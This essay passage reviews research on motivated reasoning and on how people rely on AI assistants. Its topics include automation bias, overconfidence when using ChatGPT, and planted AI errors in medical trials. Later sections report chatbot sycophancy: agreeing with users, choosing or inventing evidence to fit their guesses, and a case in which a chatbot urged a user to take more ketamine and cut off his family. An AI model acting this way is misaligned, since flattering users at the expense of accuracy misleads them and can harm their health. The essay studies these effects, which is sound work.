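The researchers then used a statistical model to compare people who got seven numeracy questions right with people who got three right. The table shows the more numerate group's advantage in the gun-control versions, in percentage points.

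| | Correct answer suited their politics | Correct answer didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 | 3 |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |

Among the less numerate, people whose politics matched the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics didn't. Among the more numerate, the gap was 45 points. In the skin-cream versions, politics made no meaningful difference for either group. The margins of error are wide, between 16 and 20 points either way, and neither figure in the last column is clearly different from zero.

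Kahan and colleagues explain this by selective effort. Suppose a liberal sees data showing that the ban increased crime. The shortcuts wrongly suggest that it reduced crime, which she expected, so she stops there. If the data instead show that the ban reduced crime, the shortcuts wrongly suggest that it increased crime. She doesn't like that answer, so she looks harder, and if she is numerate she finds the mistake.

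They add that this behaviour can be rational for the person doing it. One voter's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but she may lose friends if they all disagree with her. By the same reasoning, the problem should arise only on the few factual questions that have come to signal group loyalty. Americans don't divide along party lines, for example, over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections.

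The gap in this study widened because numerate people were right more often when the truth suited them, not because they were wrong more often when it didn't. Since the two cases were equally likely, the model's estimates imply that numeracy raised overall accuracy on the gun-control question by about 12 points for conservatives and 22 for liberals. Numerate people made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors leaned towards their own side.

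Even the claim about leaning rests on a noisy estimate. The gap widened from 25 points to 45, but that 20-point increase has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

### What happened when others repeated it

Other researchers were already trying to reproduce the result when the journal version of the study came out in 2017. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman (2017) found that people favoured their own side, but that numerate people did so no more than others.

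This led to an argument over email, which the statistician Andrew Gelman published on his blog as *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018). Kahan complained that the new study had far too few participants (55, according to a commenter on the blog), with too little variety in numeracy and politics, to count as a failed replication. Sloman accepted that the sample was much smaller and had few conservatives. But he pointed out that each person had done more tasks, and said that he and Ballarini had expected to see Kahan's pattern and had found the opposite. Gelman agreed with Kahan that "replicate" was the wrong word, and thought the study might have been too noisy to reveal much.

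I wouldn't put weight on a null result from so few people. Ballarini and Sloman's other finding is more interesting, but the same caution applies.

When people had to weigh competing readings of the data before answering, more numerate people chose the correct one more often, even when it contradicted their beliefs. This fits Kahan's explanation. If numerate people go wrong because they stop thinking too early, prompting them to consider the alternative should help them more than extra ability would.

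Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, tested 746 people, most of them British. Their political version was about whether a stricter entry policy for immigrants reduced radicalisation. Political outlook again affected the answers, but the researchers found no sign that it affected numerate people more or less than others. They had planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money, so they could have missed a small effect. Unlike Kahan, they had also asked everyone to spend ten minutes researching the topic area first.

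Connor and colleagues knew of four earlier reports that had reproduced Kahan's result. One was by Kahan and Ellen Peters, with 1,596 people, and another, with 504 Australians, used climate change as the topic. Three years later, in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) listed one successful replication by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. They put *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Emil Persson and colleagues, among the mixed ones.

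Kahan and Peters responded to the failures by arguing that the effect would show up only in a large sample of typical Americans. To meet this objection, Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel built to represent the US population, and checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. They used the numbers from Kahan's table and five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. They also published their analysis plan in advance.

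People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. The same increase in numeracy raised accuracy by 11.1 points when the answer suited their politics and by 11.0 points when it didn't. On gun control, the topic Kahan used, the result was the opposite of his, with a bias of about 2 points in the more numerate half and 19 points in the less numerate half, though that difference could be chance. Only taxation showed a pattern like Kahan's, and that could be chance too.

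This is the strongest single test of the idea, although some of the printed margins of error look wrong. The confidence interval for the overall effect of numeracy runs from 3.5 to 7.7 points, which excludes the estimate of 11.1 points. Several other intervals contain their estimates but are oddly lopsided, including the one for the difference between welcome and unwelcome answers, so it's hard to tell exactly how large a difference the data rule out.

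One later study keeps the question slightly open. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave the skin-cream and gun-control problems to 1,000 Americans. They found Kahan's effect when they classified people by their prior beliefs about gun control, but not when they classified them by political identity. Perhaps numerate people defend particular beliefs more than their party. But Stagnaro and colleagues also measured prior beliefs and found no such pattern. Stagnaro's result deserves more weight because the sample was larger and more representative, and because Yu and Opfer registered their plan only after analysing the first 429 participants.

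### Accuracy and fairness are different things

Stagnaro and colleagues found that more numerate people were more accurate but just as biased. For example, one person might correctly read 45% of tables whose results they welcome and 36% of those they don't, while a more numerate person manages 67% and 58%. The second person makes far fewer mistakes, but the gap is 9 points for both.

Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak (2013) reviewed research that used many different methods and concluded in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* that the size of a person's myside bias has very little to do with their intelligence. Intelligence tests therefore don't measure the ability to avoid this bias, even indirectly. An employer who hires the highest scorers will get people who are better at many kinds of reasoning, but can't expect them to be fairer to ideas they dislike.

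Intelligence doesn't seem to help people notice their own bias either. Most people think others are more prone to bias than they are, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) found that people with higher cognitive ability had a blind spot at least as large as other people's. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases. Someone who believes she has already allowed for her own bias has little reason to ask anyone else to check her work.

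### True and false news

Reading a table is a narrow task, but researchers have also tested people on news headlines. In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) combined the raw data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about whether headlines were true. They separately measured how well people tell true headlines from false ones and how readily they call headlines true in general, which a simple accuracy score mixes together.

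People who did well on puzzles like the bat and the ball were considerably better at telling true headlines from false ones. They were also more sceptical of headlines in general. Everyone was more willing to believe headlines that favoured their own party, but this bias was somewhat stronger among people who did well on the puzzles. Sultan and colleagues recommend treating this last result with caution because the effect is small and some large, representative studies haven't found it. They also note that people may believe headlines that favour their party partly because they have seen them before, since familiarity makes a headline seem true.

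Both effects can exist at once. In this invented example, two readers each judge 400 headlines, 100 of each kind.

| Number accepted as true, out of 100 | Less analytical reader | More analytical reader |
|---|---|---|
| True, favours own side | 65 | 80 |
| False, favours own side | 40 | 30 |
| True, favours other side | 55 | 62 |
| False, favours other side | 30 | 14 |

The less analytical reader makes 150 mistakes and the more analytical reader makes 102. Some of these mistakes favour the reader's own side, because the reader either accepts a false claim that suits it or rejects a true claim that doesn't. The more analytical reader makes fewer of these too, 68 compared with 85, but they are a larger share of her mistakes, 67% compared with 57%.

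A higher proportion like that could matter in a group, because members of the same party will tend to make these mistakes in the same direction. A party of analytical readers would therefore gain less from pooling its members' judgements than their individual scores suggest, but it would still be better informed than a party of unanalytical readers.

In these experiments, education had no clear effect on how well people told true headlines from false ones, and more educated people were slightly more likely to believe both kinds. However, Sultan and colleagues estimated the effect of education while holding analytical thinking constant, so their estimate leaves out any benefit education has by making people more analytical.

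### Real and imaginary conspiracies

Researchers who test people only on false claims can mistake suspicion for good judgement, because someone who rejects everything will get a perfect score. This is a particular problem in research on conspiracy theories, where most studies ask only about theories that lack good evidence. Some conspiracies really happened, including Watergate and tobacco companies' suppression of research that threatened their interests.

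*Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* (Robson, Martire and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 247, 663 and 343 participants, in which people rated 16 verified conspiracies and 16 unverified ones. Its measure of discrimination is roughly the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen verified conspiracy higher than a randomly chosen unverified one. A person who can't tell them apart scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. The studies' averages were 0.58, 0.61 and 0.63, so most people weren't good at this.

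People who were better at telling the two kinds of conspiracy apart also did better on tests of general knowledge, scientific reasoning and cognitive reflection, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.41. In the second study, the researchers divided people into good discriminators, believers (who believed most conspiracies of both kinds) and sceptics (who rejected most of both kinds). The good discriminators answered an average of 7.7 out of 11 scientific reasoning questions correctly, compared with 6.2 for the sceptics and 5.6 for the believers. The difference between sceptics and believers wasn't statistically significant.

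In the third study, the sceptics scored higher than the believers on scientific reasoning and cognitive reflection. That advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the sceptics being slightly better at telling the two kinds of claim apart. So ability is linked much more to making that distinction than to a general tendency to reject claims.

Robson and colleagues deliberately recruited many people who believed fringe theories, so the averages don't describe the public. The studies also use "verified" as a stand-in for "true", though some unverified conspiracies may be real. And people may do well because they know more history, since someone who has never heard of Watergate can't work out by reasoning alone that it happened. When the researchers considered all their measures together, general knowledge predicted discrimination in every study, while cognitive reflection didn't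 reliably improve the prediction.

### Comparing people is not the same as changing them

Almost all of these findings compare one person with another, whereas amplification changes what a given person can do. Kahan and colleagues randomly assigned which table people saw, so they could be confident that the gun-control story itself changed people's answers, but they couldn't randomly assign numeracy. Taber and Lodge acknowledged the same limitation in a footnote, calling their design "quasi-experimental" because they had measured political knowledge instead of assigning it.

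Numerate people differ from others in many ways besides numeracy. Some probably score well because they take surveys seriously, and the same care would help them read the table, so the experiments would exaggerate the benefit of numeracy. The experiments could also exaggerate the bias. If numerate people follow politics more closely, they will see sooner which result their party would prefer, and researchers could mistake an effect of political interest for an effect of ability. In the study by Connor and colleagues, participants with more egalitarian views also had higher numeracy scores, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

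How a person became capable also matters. Someone who is good with numbers at 40 has usually had decades of teachers and colleagues pointing out her mistakes, and may have learned some caution from them. Someone who gained the same ability next month from a drug or a device wouldn't have had that correction. But new ability could also lead someone to re-examine beliefs they had formed with less of it.

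Outside an experiment, people also choose their own questions. An analyst who improves from 70% to 85% accuracy on her usual problems may move on to harder ones and be right 70% of the time again. If a whole population becomes more able, the people who write its propaganda become more able too. Comparing individuals within one society can't reveal either effect, and it provides even less guidance about people far more intelligent than anyone alive today.

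An experiment that gives randomly chosen people extra help comes closest to a direct test. In one such experiment, Connor and colleagues sent half their participants to a website that pairs articles with rebuttals and let the other half search the internet as they liked. The two groups did equally well on the table. But the website didn't work properly for some participants, and both groups did research, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether research helps.

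Yu and Opfer had more success with a simpler aid. They replaced the table with two number lines of equal length, one for each group of cities or patients, shaded green for the proportion of good outcomes and red for the proportion of bad ones. People could compare two lengths instead of working out two fractions. Accuracy was 75% higher with the number lines than with the table. Since about half of all answers were right, this implies that roughly 36% were correct with the table and 64% with the lines.

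The number lines helped people whether the data supported or contradicted their politics. They made the right answer nearly as easy to see as the wrong one, so people had less opportunity to stop early at the answer they preferred. This worked on a problem with a definite answer, where participants already had all the numbers they needed.

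## Whether people notice when an AI assistant is wrong

The number lines in Yu and Opfer's experiment made data easier to read but left people to draw the conclusion. An AI assistant usually supplies the conclusion too, and the user accepts or rejects it. If the assistant is right more often than the user, accepting its answers raises the user's average accuracy. Its mistakes affect the final result only when the user accepts them, so it matters whether the user accepts its correct answers more often than its wrong ones.

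Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 questions that have one right answer each. Alone, either of them would get 60 right. They use the same assistant, which gets 80 right, and both accept 95% of its right answers. Ana accepts 90% of its wrong answers, while Ben accepts 40%. When they reject a wrong answer, they find the right one half the time.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's right answers accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 76 |
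| Assistant's wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 18 | 8 |
| Wrong answers rejected and put right | 1 | 6 |
| Final score | 77 | 82 |

Ana does much better than she would alone, even though she catches almost none of the assistant's mistakes. But 18 of her 23 mistakes now come from the assistant. Being more suspicious of all its answers wouldn't help her. If she accepted only 70% of them, right and wrong alike, her score would fall to 59, slightly below what she would get alone.

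The general formula is:

share right = *aR* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *W*)*h*

Here *a* is the assistant's accuracy, *R* and *W* are the shares of its right and wrong answers that the user accepts, and *h* is her chance of finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Because a final score can't show *R* and *W* separately, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measures how often people agree with an AI's correct answers and how often they recover from its incorrect ones.

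### Higher scores, unexpected mistakes

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, appeared beside each problem, and participants had to consult it at least once each time. On average, they solved 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who had no AI solved an average of 9.5. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the participants with AI had about twice the earlier sample's bias towards overestimating themselves.

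These participants might have judged themselves badly because they had no reason to try, so the researchers ran a second study that promised a bonus for accurate self-assessment. They also recruited a new group to work without AI, because the earlier sample had not been offered a bonus.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 245 | 207 |
| Average score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
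| Average estimate of own score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The gain in score held up, but the larger overestimate didn't, since people without AI overestimated themselves by just as much. The title of Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore too strong.

The same figures are less reassuring as proportions, because people with ChatGPT expected a smaller share of their mistakes. They made 6.7 mistakes on average and expected 2.9, or 43% of the actual number. People without it made 10.3 and expected 6.4, or 62%. The ChatGPT group made fewer mistakes, but both groups underestimated their total by about four.

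The two groups were about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer from the same person were compared, the person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and about 61% without it, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI but 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. This weakens the comparison, because the remaining people without AI may have been unusually careful.

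People using ChatGPT also scored slightly lower than ChatGPT alone, which averaged 13.65. They lost at least as much by overruling it when it was right as they gained by correcting it. In the first study, 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer without examining it.

Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said in the press release that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The correlation between technical knowledge of AI and the size of the overestimate was weak, at about 0.2. The questionnaire also asked people to rate their own knowledge, so it may partly measure how highly they think of themselves.

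### An assistant that is wrong half the time

Some of the same researchers later tested people with a much less reliable assistant. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten LSAT problems, chosen so that the AI would get exactly five right. Anyone who accepted every AI answer would score five out of ten.

People who saw only the AI's answers scored 6.2 on average, so they noticed some of its mistakes. By the formula above, they corrected about 24% of the wrong answers if they accepted all five correct ones, and more if they rejected any correct ones.

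They still thought they had scored 7.9. Their estimates were also only weakly related to their actual scores, with a correlation of about 0.10. Some of the overestimate comes from the study's design, because the researchers had picked problems that the AI often failed and didn't tell participants how often it was right. People used to a more reliable assistant would expect a higher score.

A different group saw a summary of the AI's reasoning along with each answer. They trusted the AI slightly more (3.8 versus 3.6 on a five-point scale) but scored about the same and overestimated themselves about as much.

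People who saw the full reasoning did worse. They scored 5.5 and overestimated by 2.4 points, while people who saw only answers overestimated by 1.7. It's hard to attribute the difference to the length of the reasoning, because the full-reasoning group also used a different model, gpt-oss-20b instead of GPT-5, and had to press a button to see its final answer.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews other evidence on explanations. In an experiment by Mark Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Moritz von Zahn and colleagues found that explanations could help people judge better when to delegate, if the explanations made it easy to see how the person's reasoning differed from the AI's. An explanation that agrees with what the user already believes won't reveal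 such differences.

Overconfidence can also make people reject good advice. Koch cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. In the earlier example, these rejections would lower *R* instead of raising *W*.

### Doctors and planted errors

AI advice can help medical trainees a great deal. The trial in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly assigned 68 students to work with or without a language model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and zero.

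*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025, that tested what happens when an AI's advice is wrong. "Automation bias" means relying too much on a machine's output. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Each assessed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly gave some physicians error-free suggestions and the others suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors.

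Physicians who received flawed advice scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning. Only about 70% of physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. Their training clearly didn't make them immune to flawed advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it's unclear whether training helped.

The 14 points are the difference in score between doctors given flawed advice and doctors given perfect advice. Some of that difference comes from the perfect advice helping the second group. Doctors with no AI might have scored above both groups, below both or in between. To estimate the overall effect in a real hospital, one would also need to know how often its AI makes errors like these.

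An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how experience affects whether people accept wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
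|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference. A hospital that tested its staff with a system that never erred would conclude that its novices were nearly as good as its experts. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got over half of these images wrong. The study didn't test the same people on the same images without suggestions, so here too part of the drop reflects the loss of good advice.

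An organisation that wants to know whether its staff catch an assistant's errors has to include some errors in the test, much as the team in the earlier audit planted mistakes to test its reviewers.

### When the AI's confidence helps

A user who can't tell whether an answer is wrong may still be able to use the AI's confidence in it. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with 110 Americans. Participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. Their average accuracy rose from 55% to 73%.

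The size of the gain depended on which of five AI assistants a participant had. Li and Steyvers varied the assistants' accuracy and their "metacognitive sensitivity", or how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They measured this as the chance that the AI is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one.

An AI's confidence can be well calibrated without being sensitive, meaning higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An AI that is right 66% of the time and reports 66% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to reject.

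| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | Users' accuracy after advice | Accuracy of an ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 89% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 99% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 99% | 78% | 77% |

The last column applies the paper's formula to an imaginary user who would be right 55% of the time alone and is equally sure of every answer. She keeps her own answer when the AI's confidence implies that it is less likely to be right than she is, and otherwise follows the AI. Her accuracy is therefore:

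share right = (share of answers she keeps × 0.55) + share where she follows the AI and it is right

If the AI's confidence perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, she would follow a 66% accurate AI on exactly the 66% of questions it got right. She would get 55% of the remaining 34% right herself, for a total of about 85%. Real users can occasionally beat the figures in the table because they can also use their own confidence, which varies from answer to answer.

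The fifth AI was no more accurate than its users, yet people did better with it than with any of the first three, which were right 66% of the time. An organisation that chooses an assistant by accuracy alone could pick one that leaves more errors in its final work. Accuracy still matters most for users who know nothing about the question, since they have no better answer of their own.

The experiment showed participants the right answer after each of 100 rounds, so they could learn how well the AI's confidence predicted whether it was right. Users often don't get this feedback. Someone asking a chatbot for legal advice may not find out for months whether it was right, if ever. Each group also had only 21 to 23 people, and counting dots involves much less reasoning than most uses of AI.

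In an experiment by Jingshu Li and colleagues that Koch summarises, participants' confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, and the effect persisted after they stopped working with the AI. An assistant that sounds sure of everything may therefore weaken the doubts that would lead people to check its answers.

### Programmers who felt faster

People can also misjudge how much an assistant helps them. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment on this, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI.

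The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

METR no longer finds this slowdown. It began a new round in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, while newly recruited ones took 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. METR thought the estimates probably understated the benefit, because many programmers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI and left those tasks out of the experiment.

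Skilled people doing familiar work thought the AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, which shows that a user's impression of being helped is poor evidence of help. The study measured time, not mistakes, so it doesn't show that they missed errors in the AI's code.

Impressions of harm deserve similar caution. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, found only 21 empirical papers about AI among 584 on digital technology, and the AI papers relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. By design, the review covered only evidence of harm, so it can't show whether the harms outweigh the benefits.

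### Feedback on how people use an assistant

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against the idea that using AI generally makes people overconfident. In its experiment, 704 people in Britain practised ten fraction problems. Most participants had an AI assistant that gave hints by default and full answers only on request. Participants then predicted how many of six new problems they would solve without AI, and tried them.

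The researchers found no significant difference between the conditions, including the one without AI, in how well people predicted their scores. On average, people underestimated themselves, so practising with AI doesn't always inflate people's view of their own ability.

This doesn't contradict the evidence that people accept wrong advice. The researchers adjusted the assistant until every number it gave in their trial runs was correct, so participants had few if any AI mistakes to notice. The participants also predicted how well they would do without AI, whereas Fernandes and colleagues asked people to judge work they had just done with it.

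Maier and colleagues also tested "metacognitive feedback", or feedback that helps people monitor their own thinking. After each practice problem, some participants read a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding. The message didn't tell them how much help to ask for next time.

| | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test problems solved without AI |
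|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with a points reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and reward | 10% | 64% |

Across the AI groups, feedback cut the odds of asking for a full answer by about half and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half. Both results narrowly passed the one-sided tests the researchers had planned. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of solving a test problem runs from a 2% reduction to a 133% increase.

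The feedback seems to have worked mainly by interrupting the habit of asking for full answers. After asking for one full answer, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. The reward, which gave fewer points for a correct answer the more help someone used, made people use the assistant less overall, but it didn't significantly reduce requests for full answers or improve test scores.

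Feedback changed what people did but didn't make them significantly better at predicting their scores or telling their right answers from their wrong ones. People who received feedback without the reward did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI.

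## Whether talking with AI strengthens or corrects false beliefs

The mistakes that Ana, Ben and the radiologists had to catch were unrelated to their existing beliefs. In open conversation, people often state their view before they get an answer, and the answer may lean towards it. This is sycophancy again, pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic chatbot may say something false, or it may mention only the true things that suit the user's view, which is harder to notice.

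Chatbots learn to agree with users partly because developers train them on users' ratings, and users tend to rate agreeable answers highly. In the user studies reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an AI designed to be objective 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic version 4.47.

### How agreement can pass for evidence

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how sycophancy can mislead someone who reasons perfectly well. When the user states a guess, the assistant picks examples that fit it, and the user takes them for a fair sample of the world.

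Suppose Maya runs a café and wonders whether her customers like the new menu. If they do, 70% of their comments will be favourable, and if they don't, 30% will be. She is 60% sure that they like it, but in fact they don't. She tells an assistant her guess and asks it to show her a customer's comment, which turns out to be favourable. By Bayes's rule, her new belief that customers like the menu should be:

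(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.42 / 0.54 = 78%

An unfavourable comment would have lowered it to 39%. Maya's arithmetic is right in both cases, but how often she sees each kind of comment depends on how the assistant picks them.

| How the assistant picks the comment | Chance that it is favourable | Maya's average belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the real comments | 30% | 51% |
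| As if her guess were true | 70% | 66% |

Comments picked at random move her towards the truth on average, but she moves away from it when the assistant picks comments that fit her guess. Five favourable comments in a row would make her 99% sure that customers like the menu. If she knew how the assistant had chosen them, she would ignore them all, because they would look the same whether or not customers liked it.

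Batista and Griffiths also prove a more general result. Suppose 100 café owners are each 60% sure that customers like the menu, with 60 guessing that they do and 40 that they don't. If the assistant fits a comment to each owner's guess, the owners' average belief afterwards is still exactly 60%. If they keep restating their current guess and asking for more comments, about 60 will end up nearly certain of the wrong answer and 40 nearly certain of the right one. The group becomes much more confident without learning anything. With random comments, nearly all 100 would eventually reach the truth.

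These owners' only mistake is to trust the sample, and they can make it without any myside bias. Better reasoning from evidence would therefore protect them only if it also made them ask where the evidence came from.

### A guessing game with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would usually test a set like 8-10-12, which fitted that guess. The real rule was any increasing numbers, so the test came back positive and didn't show that the guess was wrong.

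In the new version, 557 people saw 2-4-6 and then got further sets of three numbers from an AI agent running GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the agent.

| What the agent did | Participants who found the rule |
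|---|---|
| Showed random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed sets that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant, with no instructions about which sets to show | 11.8% |
| Showed sets that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no special instructions | 5.9% |

People with the ordinary, uninstructed agent found the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random sets. Their confidence rose by an average of 5 points out of 100, while the confidence of those who saw random sets fell by 57 points. Most of the random group never found the rule either, but they learned that their guess was wrong.

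Only the comparison between the ordinary and random groups is convincing. More people dropped out of the random group than the others, but even if every dropout had failed, about a quarter of that group would still have found the rule. The gap between agents that confirmed guesses and agents that disproved them (8.4% against 14.1%) could be due to chance. The agent told to flatter people did at least as well as the ordinary one, which suggests that the choice of examples does more harm than the flattery.

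The experiment had no group that played the game without AI. Since Wason's participants mostly chose confirming examples for themselves, it can't show that the ordinary agent left people worse off than they would have been on their own. It does show that the agent didn't correct their habits, though it had access to the rule and could easily have shown them an example that contradicted their guess. The task was also abstract, and participants had nothing at stake.

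### A simulated spiral

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office work. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) gives his case as an example of delusional spiralling, in which someone becomes dangerously confident of an outlandish belief over a long series of chatbot conversations. The paper cites the Human Line Project's count of almost 300 known cases.

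To test whether sycophancy alone could cause this, they simulated a user who starts out undecided about a claim, such as "vaccines are safe," which is true in the simulation. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot looks at two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
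3. The bot replies. Some of the time it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports her opinion, even if it has to make it up. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes's rule, on the assumption that every reply is a true fact picked at random.

Each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds on the false claim by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. A user who starts at 50% reaches that level once replies supporting the claim outnumber replies against it by 12.

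The researchers varied the proportion of sycophantic replies from zero to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points and ran 10,000 conversations at each level. With an impartial bot, catastrophic spirals were very rare, because the chance of a long enough run of true but misleading facts is below 1%. Even 10% sycophancy raised the rate significantly, and at 100% it reached one half. Fully sycophantic replies depend only on what the user says and carry no information about vaccines, so the user is as likely to become sure of the falsehood as of the truth.

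The researchers also simulated a bot that made up claims at random rather than to please the user. It misled users too, but less often at every level. A flattering falsehood changes what the user says, which changes the bot's next reply, whereas a random falsehood doesn't make the next one more likely to support the same belief.

### Warnings and truthful flattery

Chandra and colleagues simulated two obvious remedies. One was to stop the bot from making things up. This reduced spirals, but they still became more common as sycophancy increased, because the bot could choose which truths to mention.

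A truthful bot can still be sycophantic by choosing which facts to mention. Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous. An impartial bot will mention a worrying fact 40% of the time. A fully sycophantic but truthful bot with two facts to choose from will mention a worrying one whenever either is worrying, which is 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). With ten facts, it could do so 99% of the time. The simulation gave the bot only two, so it may overstate how much truthfulness would protect users on a subject where a chatbot can draw on thousands of facts.

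The other remedy is to warn the user. An "informed" user knows exactly how a sycophantic bot behaves, and works out from its replies both how sycophantic it is and whether the claim is true. Informed users spiralled much less often, but still significantly more often than with an impartial bot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. The rate fell at higher levels because extreme flattery is easy to spot. With both remedies combined, the truthful bot misled informed users more often than the bot that made things up, probably because selective truths leave fewer signs of flattery.

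These effects on informed users are small, because someone who understands the bot correctly can't often be both sure and wrong. Averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is about 1% at most. Chandra and colleagues argue that small increases still matter, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

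The simulation shows that sycophancy can produce spirals without any faulty reasoning, but not how often this happens to real people. The simulated user has no friends or other sources and can't end the conversation. She also gives the hundredth reply as much weight as the first, whereas real people may get bored or suspicious.

The actual rate of sycophancy is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues estimate it at roughly 50% to 70%, citing tests by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that those tests found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but a change from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot slants its evidence during a long conversation.

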